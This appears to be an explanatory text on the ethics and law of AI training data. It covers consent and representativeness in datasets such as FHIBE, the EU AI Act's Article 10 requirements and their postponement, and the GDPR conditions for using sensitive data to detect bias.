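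The people who supply data may not be the ones who benefit from it. Jo and Gebru cite research showing that face recognition benchmarks at the US standards institute NIST included pictures of vulnerable people who had not consented. FHIBE's participants did consent, but 71.5% of its images come from lower-middle-income economies. Paying many times the minimum wage is generous, but it can also make an offer hard for a poor person to refuse. Xiang and colleagues told their suppliers not to coerce anyone, which forbids threats, but people may still take part because they need the money.

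Asking for consent can make a dataset less representative. Suppose a collector asks 1,000 men and 1,000 women for photographs, and 60% of the men but only 20% of the women agree. Women then make up 200 of the 800 participants, or 25%. Inviting 3,000 women would produce equal numbers, but it would not remove any differences between the women who agree and those who refuse, for instance in age, religion or dress. A collector who respects refusals has to accept some uncertainty about the people who refused.

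The right to withdraw has limits. Sony can delete a photograph from FHIBE, but it may not be able to remove it from every copy already downloaded. If a developer had trained a model on the photograph, deleting it would not change the model.

Testing for unfairness also requires a record of each person's group. Researchers who lack this information often guess race and gender from pictures, which Xiang and colleagues say can entrench stereotypes and harm people when the guess is wrong. Asking people to describe themselves is usually more respectful. But Jo and Gebru point out that researchers studying discrimination may need to know how other people perceive someone, because discrimination depends on that perception.

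### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules for training data in "high-risk" systems. These include many tools for hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III), and AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I). The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the rule on data as amended in July 2026. The rule's main requirements follow, grouped by the problems they might prevent.

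| Problem | What Article 10 requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Under-representation | Data that are "sufficiently representative", with suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom the system will be used | Whether this means proportional shares or enough examples of each group |
| Label bias | Data as complete and free of errors as possible, and stated assumptions about what they measure | How to find wrong labels without better ones |
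| Correlation between group and outcome | A search for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and measures to reduce them | Which measure of fairness to use, and how large a gap is acceptable |
| Distribution shift | Data that take account of the place and circumstances in which the system will operate | What to do when these change |

These requirements cover validation and test data as well as training data. A recital to the Act adds that labels should also be representative and as free of errors as possible. If a system does not involve training a model, Article 10 covers only its test data.

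The phrase "sufficiently representative" needs interpretation because a sample can match the population and still include too few members of a group, as with the pregnant patients in the earlier example. Under Article 10, the standard depends on the system's purpose, so a developer could reasonably include more of that group than its share of the population. Developers can also meet the standard by combining datasets, so a hospital's records may still be usable even if they include too few patients from one group.

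Under the duty to state assumptions, the developer of the health tool that predicted costs would have had to write down that it used cost as a proxy for medical need. That would not have corrected the label, but it would have given a reviewer a specific claim to challenge.

Ceccon and colleagues complain that the law does not define methods for detecting and reducing bias. Technical standards should eventually supply more detail, and a company that follows the official ones will be legally presumed to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had missed two deadlines. They had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

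The delay is one reason Article 10 does not yet apply in December 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, postpones the article to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. The Commission may also limit Article 10 for some regulated products whose own safety laws protect people equally well.

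### When may developers use protected data to look for bias?

To measure a gap between ethnic groups, a developer needs to know people's ethnicity. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally forbids using this information. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) discusses this as a conflict between non-discrimination law and data protection law.

The GDPR's "special categories" differ from protected attributes. Privacy Track's *Article 9* lists racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. The list omits sex and age, so a bank can compare its errors for men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. A hospital comparing diagnoses for men and women cannot rely on those rules alone, because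 diagnoses are health data.

Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems (the organisations that develop them or put them on the market) to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 amendment replaced this with a wider permission in a new Article 4a, which already applies. The new permission also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. Article 4a does not require these additional organisations to look for bias.

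The permission is for exceptional cases in which such data are strictly necessary. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 for the wider version to keep that limit. An organisation must meet all of these conditions, on top of the GDPR's other rules:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
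- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation controls and documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not have worked.

IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* points out that a developer who is allowed to use data on ethnicity may still be unable to build a system that does not discriminate.

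Two of the safeguards in Article 4a also make fairness harder to check. Because no other party may see the data, a consortium of the kind Jo and Gebru propose could not pool them under the article and would need another legal basis, such as the explicit consent of everyone concerned. The duty to delete the data protects people from later misuse, but gaps between groups can return, as Davis and colleagues found in ten years of surgical records. An organisation that has corrected a bias and deleted the data may therefore have to collect people's ethnicity again to check whether the correction lasted.
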